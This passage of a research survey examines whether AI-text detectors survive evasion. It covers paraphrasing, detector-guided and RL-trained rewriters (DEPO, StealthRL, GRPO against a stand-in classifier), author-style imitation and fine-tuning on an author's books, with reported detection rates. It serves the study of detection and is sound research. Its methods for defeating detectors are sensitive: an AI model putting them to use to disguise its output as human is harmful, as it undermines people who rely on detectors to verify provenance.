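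### Changing or improving the imitation

An evader might try to avoid a common style by imitating a different person in each text. Rivera Soto and colleagues seem to have covered this case, because their pools mixed many imitated authors and the detectors still recognised the pools that were large enough. Changing the target evidently doesn't remove the traces the rewriter leaves in every text. A student whose style changed with every essay would also look odd to anyone comparing the essays.

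The greater threat to this view is that the gap may shrink as an attacker collects more samples. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that their rewriter came closer to a person's style when it had more of that person's writing. They concede that an attacker can collect every available sample, while the defender sees only what a user submits. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how this could work, modelling paraphrasing as a series of small steps that each replace one sentence with another acceptable phrasing. If human samples guide the choices, the distance to human writing falls towards zero as the number of steps and samples grows. With enough steps, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of samples.

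Chakraborty and colleagues show that the detector needs a number of texts proportional to 1/δ². If δ shrinks as 1/√m, that number grows in proportion to m, so an evader with ten times as many samples would force the defender to collect ten times as many texts.

That conclusion depends on strong assumptions, which Ponde and colleagues didn't test by experiment. They keep the order and number of sentences fixed, and assume that a single number describes how people choose between phrasings. That number measures how strongly people favour wording to which a language model assigns high probability, which leaves out most of what distinguishes one writer from another. They also prove a version without the single-number assumption, but it requires human samples written in answer to the same request, and it needs more of them as the number of acceptable versions of the text grows. A text of ten sentences,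 with five possible phrasings for each, has nearly ten million versions.

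## Does paraphrasing erase the fingerprint?

Ponde and colleagues' theory treats paraphrasing as a series of steps towards human writing, guided by human samples. An ordinary paraphraser has no such guide, so it may only replace one machine style with another. The three views' predictions first differ on whether paraphrasing erases the fingerprint, and the results vary greatly with how much effort goes into the rewrite.

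In 2023, paraphrasing looked like a general way to evade detection. Krishna and colleagues built a paraphraser, DIPPER, and showed that it defeated the detectors then in use. RAID, a large benchmark from 2024, made paraphrasing a standard test. Newer experiments have produced more mixed results.

### Plain rewriting

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five text classifiers on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They matched the human and ChatGPT answers for length so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by flagging long answers. They then had Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, rewrite 200 machine-written answers from HC3 and 200 from a second collection, ELI5. The light rewrite aimed for looser, less formulaic prose, and the heavy rewrite reworked the light version more aggressively. The table gives the AUROC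 for separating each version from 200 human answers.

| Classifier | HC3, original | HC3, light | HC3, heavy | ELI5, original | ELI5, light | ELI5, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.876 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.897 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.871 |
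| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.594 | 0.589 |

Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons. It dropped for DistilBERT on HC3, although Baidya and colleagues, who report that result, write that the AUROC never fell. Heavy rewriting lowered eight of the ten below their original values, but no classifier fell below 0.85 except DeBERTa on ELI5, which was already close to chance before any rewriting.

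So the fingerprint survived in the sense that detection stayed above chance. The study is much weaker evidence of usable detection, because it doesn't report results at a 1% false-positive rate. It counts a text as detected if the classifier gives it a machine probability above 0.5. By that count, RoBERTa still caught 91% of the heavily rewritten HC3 answers, and DistilBERT caught 67.5%, down from 99.5%. But false alarms must be common at that threshold, since ELECTRA gave the human answers in HC3 an average machine probability of 0.41. The rewriter was also far smaller than the models an evader could easily use.

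### The paraphraser's own fingerprint

Baidya and colleagues suggest that light rewriting fails because the rewriter adds its own patterns to the text. A language model paraphrases by writing a new text in its own style, with the original as context. It takes the content, order of points, approximate length and any copied phrases from the original. If the rewriter is a post-trained assistant, its style includes the habits that detectors look for.

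Shill and Nandi tested this idea by using DIPPER to paraphrase both 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID. They kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on unparaphrased human text. The table shows four of their nine detectors. Lastde is a zero-shot detector that reads the probabilities of successive tokens as a series.

| | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde | RADAR |
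|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, original machine text | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| AUROC, paraphrased machine text | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
| Machine texts caught, original | 74% | 69% | 41% | 24% |
| Machine texts caught, paraphrased | 68% | 59% | 18% | 21% |
| Paraphrased human texts flagged | 14% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| AUROC, both sides paraphrased | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased. People wrote the originals, so DIPPER must have introduced most of what the detector reacted to. The last row shows how much of the source's fingerprint survived, because both the human and machine texts went through DIPPER and any remaining difference has to come from the originals. In this test, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the nine detectors, compared with 0.72 to 0.87 before paraphrasing. Some of the remaining difference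 could be content, which a paraphraser is supposed to keep.

A short argument explains why paraphrasing both sides can't help an ideal detector. Suppose a rewriter R processes human and machine texts alike. Then the total variation distance between the two kinds of text can only shrink or stay the same:

TV(R(human), R(machine)) ≤ TV(human, machine).

If human and machine texts both go through R, the best detector for the rewritten texts can't outperform the best detector for the originals, because anyone with an original could run R on it and then apply the detector for rewritten text. If only the machine texts go through R, detection can improve, because only they carry the rewriter's marks. Shill and Nandi's results fit this. They tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration in two collections, including edits other than paraphrasing. Many raised the AUROC against untouched human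 text, but none gave a significant gain once the human texts had been altered in the same way.

The table also shows that Binoculars' AUROC rose while its catch rate at 1% false positives fell. The mix of generators is a likely reason. Before paraphrasing, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but it scored only 0.43 on text sampled from MPT, an older open model. DIPPER probably made texts that had passed as human look more machine-like, which raises the AUROC, and made the most obvious machine texts less obvious, which lowers the catch rate at a strict threshold.

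Shill and Nandi then tried paraphrasing as a defense, rewriting every suspect text before scoring it, since an evader can't control what the defender's paraphraser will write. They made five paraphrases each of 100 human and 100 machine texts. Paraphrasing removed most of the signal that Fast-DetectGPT relies on. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and the gap between its average scores for the two kinds of text shrank from 4.80 to 1.18.

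Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms, a cruder edit than paraphrasing with DIPPER, did more damage to some detectors. It cut the share of machine texts that Binoculars detected from 74% to 30%, because a synonym is usually less predictable than the model's own word. The two supervised detectors in the study were barely affected. RADAR's AUROC dropped by 0.008, presumably because sentence structure and most of the vocabulary stayed the same.

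### Rewriting with a detector in the loop

A more determined evader can use a detector to guide the paraphrasing. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan et al., 2025), Llama 3 8B paraphrased a text while a detector scored the most likely options for each next token. The method kept the option that made the text so far look most human. The paraphraser needs no further training.

They tested the method on 2,000 machine and 2,000 human texts from MAGE, a collection with many sources that comes with a supervised detector of the same name. The table gives the share of machine texts that each of six detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The guide was RoBERTa-Large, a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 output. GLTR is an early zero-shot detector.

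| Detector | Original | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |

Plain paraphrasing lowered MAGE's detection rate by 15 points but barely changed the rates for Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR. Two more rounds lowered MAGE's rate only to 58.5%. Paraphrasing guided by a detector was more effective, even against detectors not used in the rewriting.

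Cheng and colleagues put the average fall at 88%, relative to each detector's starting rate. That average includes two watermark detectors, which look for a statistical signal that a developer has planted in a model's word choices. The percentage exaggerates how much the attack matters for the stylistic detectors. Five of the six caught a third of the machine texts or fewer before any disguise, so only MAGE had a useful rate to lose. MAGE also had the advantage of being tested on its own collection. Plain paraphrasing alone cut the watermark detection rates from about 100% to 30% and 61%.

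Cheng and colleagues propose that the evasion transfers because good detectors converge on much the same picture of human writing, so a text that passes one will tend to pass the others. Their AUROC figures only partly fit this explanation. MAGE and RADAR each still had an AUROC of 0.77 on the paraphrases, while RoBERTa-Large's fell to 0.15, Fast-DetectGPT's to 0.34 and GLTR's to 0.40. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate the paraphrases as more human than the human text, which Rivera Soto and colleagues also saw when they trained a model against Fast-DetectGPT. Reversing RoBERTa-Large's score would separate the paraphrases from human text with an AUROC of 0.85, higher than its 0.79 on the originals, but the reversed detector would miss undisguised machine text.

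Later work trains the paraphraser itself against a detector. In Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, the method is called DEPO. Earlier methods of this kind added a reward for evasion to a reward for keeping the meaning, and the result depended on how the researchers weighted the two. DEPO makes the second a condition. For an original text x and its rewrite y, it looks for the paraphraser that

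maximises the average of 1 − P(machine | y), provided that the average similarity of x and y is at least τ,

where P is the detector's estimate that a machine wrote y and τ is a fixed limit. During training, the weight on similarity rises whenever the rewrites drift below the limit and falls again when they satisfy it.

Wang and colleagues trained DEPO against the MAGE detector and tested it on 1,600 machine texts, with the detector's threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 human texts. MAGE caught 92% of the original machine texts, 72% after plain paraphrasing and 4% after DEPO. It caught 51% after adversarial paraphrasing, but Wang and colleagues used a weaker version of that method, which picks from a few finished paraphrases. Cheng and colleagues' original method uses a detector to steer the choice of each token. When they used MAGE both to guide the paraphrasing and to test the result, it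 caught 4.5%. The two methods may therefore be closer in strength than Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

A second policy, trained against RADAR on RAID texts, cut that detector's catch rate from 37% to 4%. Each policy worked best against the detector it had trained against. On RAID texts, the policy trained against RADAR got 95% of its rewrites past RADAR and 19% past MAGE. The policy trained against MAGE got 65% past RADAR and 86% past MAGE. These four figures use the classifiers' default thresholds, so they don't compare directly with the results at 1%.

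A detector built for one kind of writing may be harder to evade. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on reviews of scientific papers from 2017 to 2019. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, it caught nearly all unaltered machine-written reviews from the next three years. DEPO weakened it less than it weakened the general-purpose detectors, which suggests that the classifier had learned features of machine-written reviews that a rewriter trained on general text would not learn to change.

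How well a paraphraser evades detection depends heavily on how far it may depart from the original. The MAGE detector gave DEPO's rewrites an average machine probability of 13% at the loosest of three similarity limits, 29% at the middle limit and 98% at the strictest. The similarity measure compares texts token by token, so it rewards keeping the wording as well as the meaning. A paraphraser that has to stay very close to the original wording apparently can't remove the features the detector relies on.

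In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used another trained paraphraser to lower the average catch rate of four open detectors to 2.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. The same paraphraser failed against GPTZero and Pangram, though Xu and colleagues' own rewriter had some success against them. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a commercial detector or a style-embedding detector, so it is unknown how their rewrites would fare against either.

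### Naming the model after a paraphrase

Attribution should be more fragile than detection, since a paraphrase can hide which model wrote the original and still read as machine-written. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how identifiable a model remains as more of the obvious evidence disappears.

They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from 19 models. The main test used one model from each of eight families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. A simple classifier, logistic regression, had to name the model behind each answer, and chance was 12.5%. It drew on four groups of features:

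- layout, length, punctuation and repetition
- vocabulary statistics and sequences of parts of speech
- short sequences of words and of characters
- a vector from a network that represents a text's meaning

All answers to a given prompt stayed together in either the training or the test set, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a topic.

The researchers then altered the answers in two ways. "Stripping" cut words from the beginning and end, where models tend to use stock phrases, and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. For paraphrasing, GPT-4o mini rewrote either about a third of the sentences or the whole answer. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with all features and with two of the feature groups alone.

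| Version of the answers | All features | Word and character sequences | Layout, length and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| Stripped | 67.0% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| A third paraphrased | 77.9% | 74.4% | 50.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Fully paraphrased and stripped | 55.9% | 53.9% | 23.1% |

A full paraphrase lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than ten points, and stripping surface features without changing the wording lowered it more. This is partly because the researchers told GPT-4o mini to preserve tone, formality, length and the broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists. Much of each model's layout therefore survived the paraphrase, as the last column shows. An evader who also asked for a different structure would remove more of the fingerprint. After both paraphrasing and stripping, the classifier identified the right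 model 56% of the time, more than four times the chance rate.

Accuracy was much lower on short texts. With 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer, it was about 22% if the words came from the beginning or middle and 27% if they came from the end, compared with about 50% for the full text of answers at least 400 words long.

The kind of task mattered even more. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on original answers to a fourth, it identified the model for 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, 88% of creative pieces, and only 36% of answers that reworked a supplied passage. Reworking a passage leaves a model fewer choices that could reveal its habits. Of the eight models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to recognise on this task, at 75%, and GPT-4.1 was at chance, though each figure rests on 40 answers. A paraphraser also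 reworks a supplied passage, so its own fingerprint may be enough to show that some model rewrote a text but not which one.

Modarres and colleagues also asked how similar two models can be before the classifier can no longer tell them apart. In these tests the classifier chose between two models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some pairs consisted of a "teacher" model and a smaller "student" distilled from it.

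| Pair of models | Original | Fully paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs of Llama models | 62–71% | 55–60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a 4B student | 74% | 66% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and an 8B student | 99.7% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B and a 2B student | 77% | 63% |

Paraphrasing and stripping brought accuracy on most of the Llama pairs close to chance. Relatives from other developers were often easier to tell apart in their original form, with accuracy of 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4 and 94% for two versions of Mistral Small. The students were at least as distinguishable from their teachers as ordinary relatives were from each other, so imitating a model's answers doesn't reproduce its fingerprint exactly. The Mistral result is suspiciously high, and accuracy was 99% using only features such as length and repetition. Perhaps the student had an obvious fault, such as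 repeating itself, that the paraphraser removed.

The finest comparison involved lightly adapted copies. Modarres and colleagues trained small add-ons for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 mathematics problems, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small change ΔW to add to them. They could then turn the adaptation up or down with a dial α:

W(α) = W₀ + αΔW.

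Averaged over all adaptation strengths, the classifier distinguished an adapted Llama from the original about 59% of the time, and an adapted Qwen about 69%. Stronger adaptation made the copies easier to recognise. The classifier could barely tell neighbouring strengths apart, with accuracy of about 52% for Llama and 56% for Qwen. This test used only unparaphrased answers, so it's unknown whether such faint differences would survive paraphrasing, though the Llama pairs suggest they wouldn't.

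Answers in Persian and Chinese kept more of their fingerprints than answers in English. After full paraphrasing and stripping, the classifier identified the right model 67% of the time in both languages. A classifier trained in one language and tested in another was right only about a third of the time on the original answers, so most of a fingerprint is specific to one language.

All of these figures apply only when the true source is one of the listed candidates. They also appear to come from a separate classifier for each version of the text, with the one tested on paraphrased answers also trained on answers from the same paraphraser. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) also trained a classifier on paraphrased text and found little loss, with accuracies of 91.4% for a group of chat models, 92.2% for instruction-tuned models and 71.7% for base models. Summarising the answers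 hid the source better than paraphrasing or translating them, which would make sense if much of the fingerprint lies in wording that a summary leaves out.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, shows what happens without that preparation. Armstrong trained a classifier to tell apart seven models by the words in their summaries of companies' financial risks, then tested it on rewritten summaries:

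| Version of the summaries | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to hide the source | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

The rewritten text still contained much of the information that had seemed lost. When Armstrong trained a similar classifier with examples of all four kinds of rewriting, it was right at least 99% of the time. When one kind was left out of training, accuracy on that kind fell to 83% in the worst case and stayed nearly perfect in the other three cases. A defender who has seen the evader's kind of rewriting therefore has a large advantage over one who hasn't, at least when one set of tools produces all the rewrites.

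Detection held up throughout. A classifier separated the same rewritten summaries from human text with an AUROC above 0.9999. The score is less impressive than it looks because the human texts were paragraphs from company filings, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise summaries. Still, the difference between the two tasks is what we would expect if the paraphraser leaves its own fingerprint, which would mask the first model's without making the text look human.

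### Why the results differ

Studies of plain paraphrasing report effects ranging from better detection to a serious loss, and much of the variation comes from the tools. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) used an older, simpler paraphraser than DIPPER, and it lowered the scores of two zero-shot detectors by between 0.7 and 5.2 points out of 100. *ARB* (2026) cites a study by Mady and colleagues in which supervised detectors lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy on ChatGPT answers that had been translated, summarised or paraphrased. Baidya and colleagues found gains for the same broad type of detector, but their light rewrite kept the answers whole, while summarising discards wording. They also measured AUROC rather than accuracy at a fixed threshold.

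Which model generated a text often affects detection more than how the text was altered. For eight of the nine detectors Shill and Nandi tested, the gap in AUROC between the easiest and hardest generators was wider than the change any alteration caused. The hardest generators were older base models. Detectors do poorly on text from such models even before it is altered, so a study that uses it has little room to show a loss, as with most detectors in Cheng and colleagues' table. A detector's results can also vary between samples. At the same false-positive rate, MAGE caught 77% of the original texts in Cheng and colleagues' test and 92% in Wang and colleagues', though both tests used texts from the same collection.

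Length has a similar effect. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate fell from 72% to 32% without any paraphrasing. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length. In a paraphrase test on short comments, length alone can therefore make a detector look fragile or deceptively strong.

Apart from these differences, the disagreement is mostly about what counts as survival. In almost every test of plain paraphrasing, the fingerprint stayed detectable above chance, and sometimes it stayed usable. Binoculars, for example, still caught 68% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. After guided paraphrasing, open detectors caught between none and 14% of texts at that rate, which makes them useless for judging one essay, although MAGE and RADAR still ranked the rewrites above human text 77% of the time.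 The fingerprint is therefore effectively gone for someone who has only the detector score for a single text, but not for someone who studies how paraphrasers work or has many texts from the same source.

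## Can prompting or fine-tuning replace the fingerprint?

Besides paraphrasing text that a model has already written, an evader can try to make the model write differently from the start, by prompting it for another style or fine-tuning it on other text. One view is that post-training leaves habits in everything a model writes, in which case a new style should hide them only partly. Another is that these habits are a fairly recent addition to a model that still knows how people write, in which case training on human prose should remove them.

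### Imitating ordinary writers from samples

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can pick up someone's style from examples alone in *Catch Me If You Can?*. They collected emails, blog posts, news articles and Reddit posts by 400 people. For each text in their test set, they gave a model a summary of the text and five other pieces by the same person, then asked it to write the text in that person's style. As a baseline, they also tested four of the six models with only the summary.

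Software trained to judge whether two texts have the same author accepted 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles and about 96% of the emails, but only 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts. The news result is weak evidence of imitation, because the software also accepted 93% to 94% of the articles that models wrote without seeing any samples. Journalists tend to stick to particular subjects, and the software probably recognised those. The samples made a clearer difference for emails, raising the share accepted from about 85% to 96%.

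Wang and colleagues also ran the texts through GPTZero. The table shows the percentage that it classed as human, for three of the models.

| Source | Samples given | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | five | 0.1 | 16.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | five | 20.5 | 54.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 |
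| Gemma 3 27B | none | 0.2 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | five | 31.4 | 43.6 | 16.1 | 7.6 |
| The human originals | | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.5 |

The samples helped Google's Gemini and Gemma evade GPTZero a good deal, but it still detected most of their output except for Gemini's emails. The samples hardly helped GPT-4o outside email. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models, so the gap between GPT-4o and the others may come from the detector rather than the other models' better imitation.

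Giving the models ten samples instead of two barely changed the results. Samples on the same topic as the target text made the imitations worse. On emails, attribution software listed the right author among its top five guesses for 36% of imitations, down from 69%. Samples of about the same length as the target raised the share of imitations that passed GPTZero from 11% to 52% on Reddit, but lowered it on news and emails. They also made the imitations match the author's measured style less often on all four kinds of text. Supplying the author's own opening words helped on all four. On blogs, the share that passed rose from 9% to 22%, counting only the part that the model wrote. Xu and colleagues had also found that human openings made continuations look more human.

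Models have improved since then. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were current in January 2026. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers, out of 3,227, whose reviews were most consistent in style. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They used a short prompt and a more detailed one with an instruction not to copy.

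They judged the results with LUAR, the kind of style network that Rivera Soto and colleagues' detector uses. The average distance between two reviews, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, was 0.197 for reviews by the same person and 0.371 for reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.265 separated the two cases best, so they counted an imitation as successful if it fell within that distance of the author's real reviews. They also counted the sentences that each model copied word for word from the samples.

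| Model | Successful imitations | Copied sentences, short request | Copied sentences, detailed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |

Gemini's imitations were an average distance of 0.300 from the author's reviews. The other five models' imitations were at least 0.377 away, farther than one reviewer typically is from another.

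Gemini's lead came largely from copying. The reviewers repeated themselves too, with 58 exact sentences appearing in both halves of their own reviews, but Gemini copied about twelve times as many, even when told not to. It also copied sentences with small edits, such as changing one reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" to "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Copying may be enough to get past a style detector, but anyone who can search the author's earlier writing would find the copied sentences quickly.

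The models more closely imitated people whose reviews were more consistent, and this pattern was statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek. The distinctiveness of a person's style made no reliable difference. Because Gupta and Ishihara picked the most consistent reviewers, the success rates would probably be lower for most people.

Finally, they trained classifiers to identify whether each review came from one of the six models or a human reviewer, and which model if so. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs was right 87% of the time, about as often as one that used the style network. It was right less than 74% of the time on Gemini's reviews, which it most often mistook for human ones. The 87% figure may overstate how much of each model's style remained. The classifier's most useful features were common words and contractions. "I've", "don't" and "you're"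 each appear twice among them, probably because some sources use curly apostrophes and others straight ones, a difference that an evader could quickly remove.

### What a prompt does change

A prompt can change a text enough to reduce the accuracy of a detector trained on only one kind of prompt. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, generated 504,000 texts with seven models, four kinds of writing and six ways of prompting. One way gave the model a human text and asked for the same style, and another had the model criticise and revise its draft until it judged the result more human than the real text. A separate detector trained on each combination was nearly perfect on text from that combination but much less accurate on text from the others.

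Xia and colleagues then compared the losses in accuracy with shifts in 80 linguistic features. Changes in verb tense and pronoun frequency correlated with the losses in some settings, but no single feature explained all the losses. This suggests that detectors trained on narrow data rely on whichever features happen to separate that data, and that a new prompt can change those features without giving the model a human style.

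Practised readers are harder to mislead. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked people to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a human or a machine. Some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or humanized. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on one article, a better result than most of the detection software achieved. These readers looked for stock vocabulary, but they also noticed how formal, original and clear an article was, which rewording may not change. Five readers are a small group, and the result applies to people with this experience, not to teachers or editors in general.

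### Training a model on one author's books

The strongest evidence that someone can replace the fingerprint comes from a study of literary imitation, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The study is mainly about copyright law, where it matters whether a copy competes with the original in the market. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and asked for an excerpt of up to 450 words in each author's style, with set content taken from a real passage.

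The human competitors were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. They received 20 sample excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages used in the test. They had a model describe what happens in each passage, then trained the copy to write the passage from the description. Both this method and the one Xu and colleagues used to train their rewriter teach a model to recover human prose from a machine's summary or paraphrase of it.

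The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees then compared machine and human excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The researchers also ran all 330 excerpts through Pangram and GPTZero, and counted a text as machine-written if it scored at least 0.9. The table gives the results, with those for prompting averaged over the three models.

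| | Prompted models | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| Flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |
| Writers preferred the machine's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers preferred the machine's quality | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers preferred the machine's style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers preferred the machine's quality | 57% | 70% |

The detectors flagged none of the 150 human excerpts at that threshold. Giving a prompted model twenty samples and a description of the style therefore did almost nothing to get it past Pangram. Ameen and colleagues had found that Gemini's rewrites in a named author's style mostly passed QuillBot's detector, so whether a prompt works depends heavily on the detector.

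One task was to retell a scene from Han Kang's *The White Book* in which a woman gives birth alone in early winter. In Claude's version, the night is "like a blade of ice pressed against her spine", and the pain resembles continents tearing apart. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote that the mother "filled the biggest rice bowl with water" and waited for it to boil. The writers who judged the pairs often complained about the prompted models' overwrought metaphors and praised the fine-tuned models' distinctive voice.

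Copying doesn't seem to explain this result, although it did explain the one for Gemini's product reviews. In the median fine-tuned excerpt, about 4% of the text consisted of phrases from the author's books. The highest share was 10%, and five excerpts had none. Some of the shared phrases came from the outline the model had to follow.

Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's style for 29 of the 30 authors. The exception was Tony Tulathimutte, whose voice is full of internet slang and self-mockery. Only 18% of judgements favoured the model's version of his style, although 56% favoured its quality.

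### Clichés, and whether the signature shrank or was only hidden

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know why the writers disliked text that Pangram flagged. Among the prompted excerpts, the odds that a writer would choose an excerpt for its style were about one-sixth as high at the highest possible Pangram score as at the lowest. The other readers showed no such dislike.

One suspect was cliché. The researchers had Claude list the clichés in each excerpt, two of them independently struck out phrases that weren't really clichés, and they kept only the phrases that both had accepted. They then calculated

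cliché density = 100 × (words in clichés) / (words in the excerpt).

Next they asked how much of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' choices runs through clichés, using a method called mediation analysis. In its usual form, the share that runs through a feature is

(a × b) / c,

where a measures how closely the feature goes with the Pangram score, b measures how strongly the feature affects the choice when the score is held fixed, and c is the total effect of the score on the choice. For the prompted excerpts, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the effect. For the fine-tuned ones it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. With the other two features in the analysis included, the share fell from 25.4% to slightly below zero.

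From this the researchers conclude that fine-tuning reduces the machine signature instead of masking it. The writers came to prefer the machine's excerpts. If training had only masked the signature, Pangram would have stopped detecting the clichés, but the writers would still have disliked them.

The change in preference supports this conclusion better than the mediation analysis does. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only one excerpt in 30, so its scores can't have varied much, and clichés would have had almost nothing to explain, whether they had disappeared or Pangram had stopped reacting to them. A fall in cliché density from the prompted excerpts to the fine-tuned ones would be more direct evidence. Even before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for only about a sixth of the effect, so Pangram and the writers must both have reacted mostly to something else.

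Fine-tuned models sometimes make grammatical slips or contradict themselves, so the researchers had ordinary GPT-4o correct the excerpts before anyone judged them. This makes it more surprising that Pangram passed 29 of 30, since the last model to edit every text had its post-trained habits intact. Light correction evidently doesn't restore the fingerprint, which fits the earlier finding that machine editing leaves a much weaker trace than machine writing.

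Training a model and generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for the same amount. The model's cost excludes the work of turning separate excerpts into a coherent book. Readers' preferences showed no relation to how much the author had published, although the training sets ranged from about 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens.

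These models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Xu and colleagues suspected that this service added post-training of its own when their method failed on GPT-4.1-nano. The success with GPT-4o counts against the idea that the service always preserves an assistant's style. But the two studies used different models and very different training sets, and OpenAI may have changed the service between them.

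### Training a model against a detector

An evader who only wants to pass a detector can use the detector's scores as the training signal, without any human prose. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) rewarded Llama 2 7B for text that a detector scored as human, while limiting how far the model could move from its original behaviour. Less than a day of training cut the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large detector from 0.84 to 0.63 with little loss of fluency, and the evasion carried over to some other detectors. Rivera Soto and colleagues later repeated the attack against Fast-DetectGPT and found that it barely affected a style-embedding detector.

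ELOQUENT is a yearly competition whose Voight-Kampff task asks teams to generate text that other researchers' detectors, which the teams don't see in advance, will take for human. In 2025 the strongest entries translated text into another language and back or made character-level changes, while prompts that asked a model to adopt a human persona did worse. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, instead used reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2 3B, a small instruction-tuned model.

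As a stand-in for the hidden detectors, they trained a classifier on data from the previous year's competition, where it reached an F1 of 99%. As with DEPO, the reward r for a text was one minus the classifier's estimate that a machine wrote it. The training method, GRPO, compares several texts with one another instead of judging each on an absolute scale. Each text's advantage is

(r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

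and the model becomes more likely to produce texts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the original model.

The researchers compared full training, which can change every weight in the model, with a LoRA add-on. They gave each version up to ten tries at each of 66 requests and kept a text that the stand-in passed, if any did.

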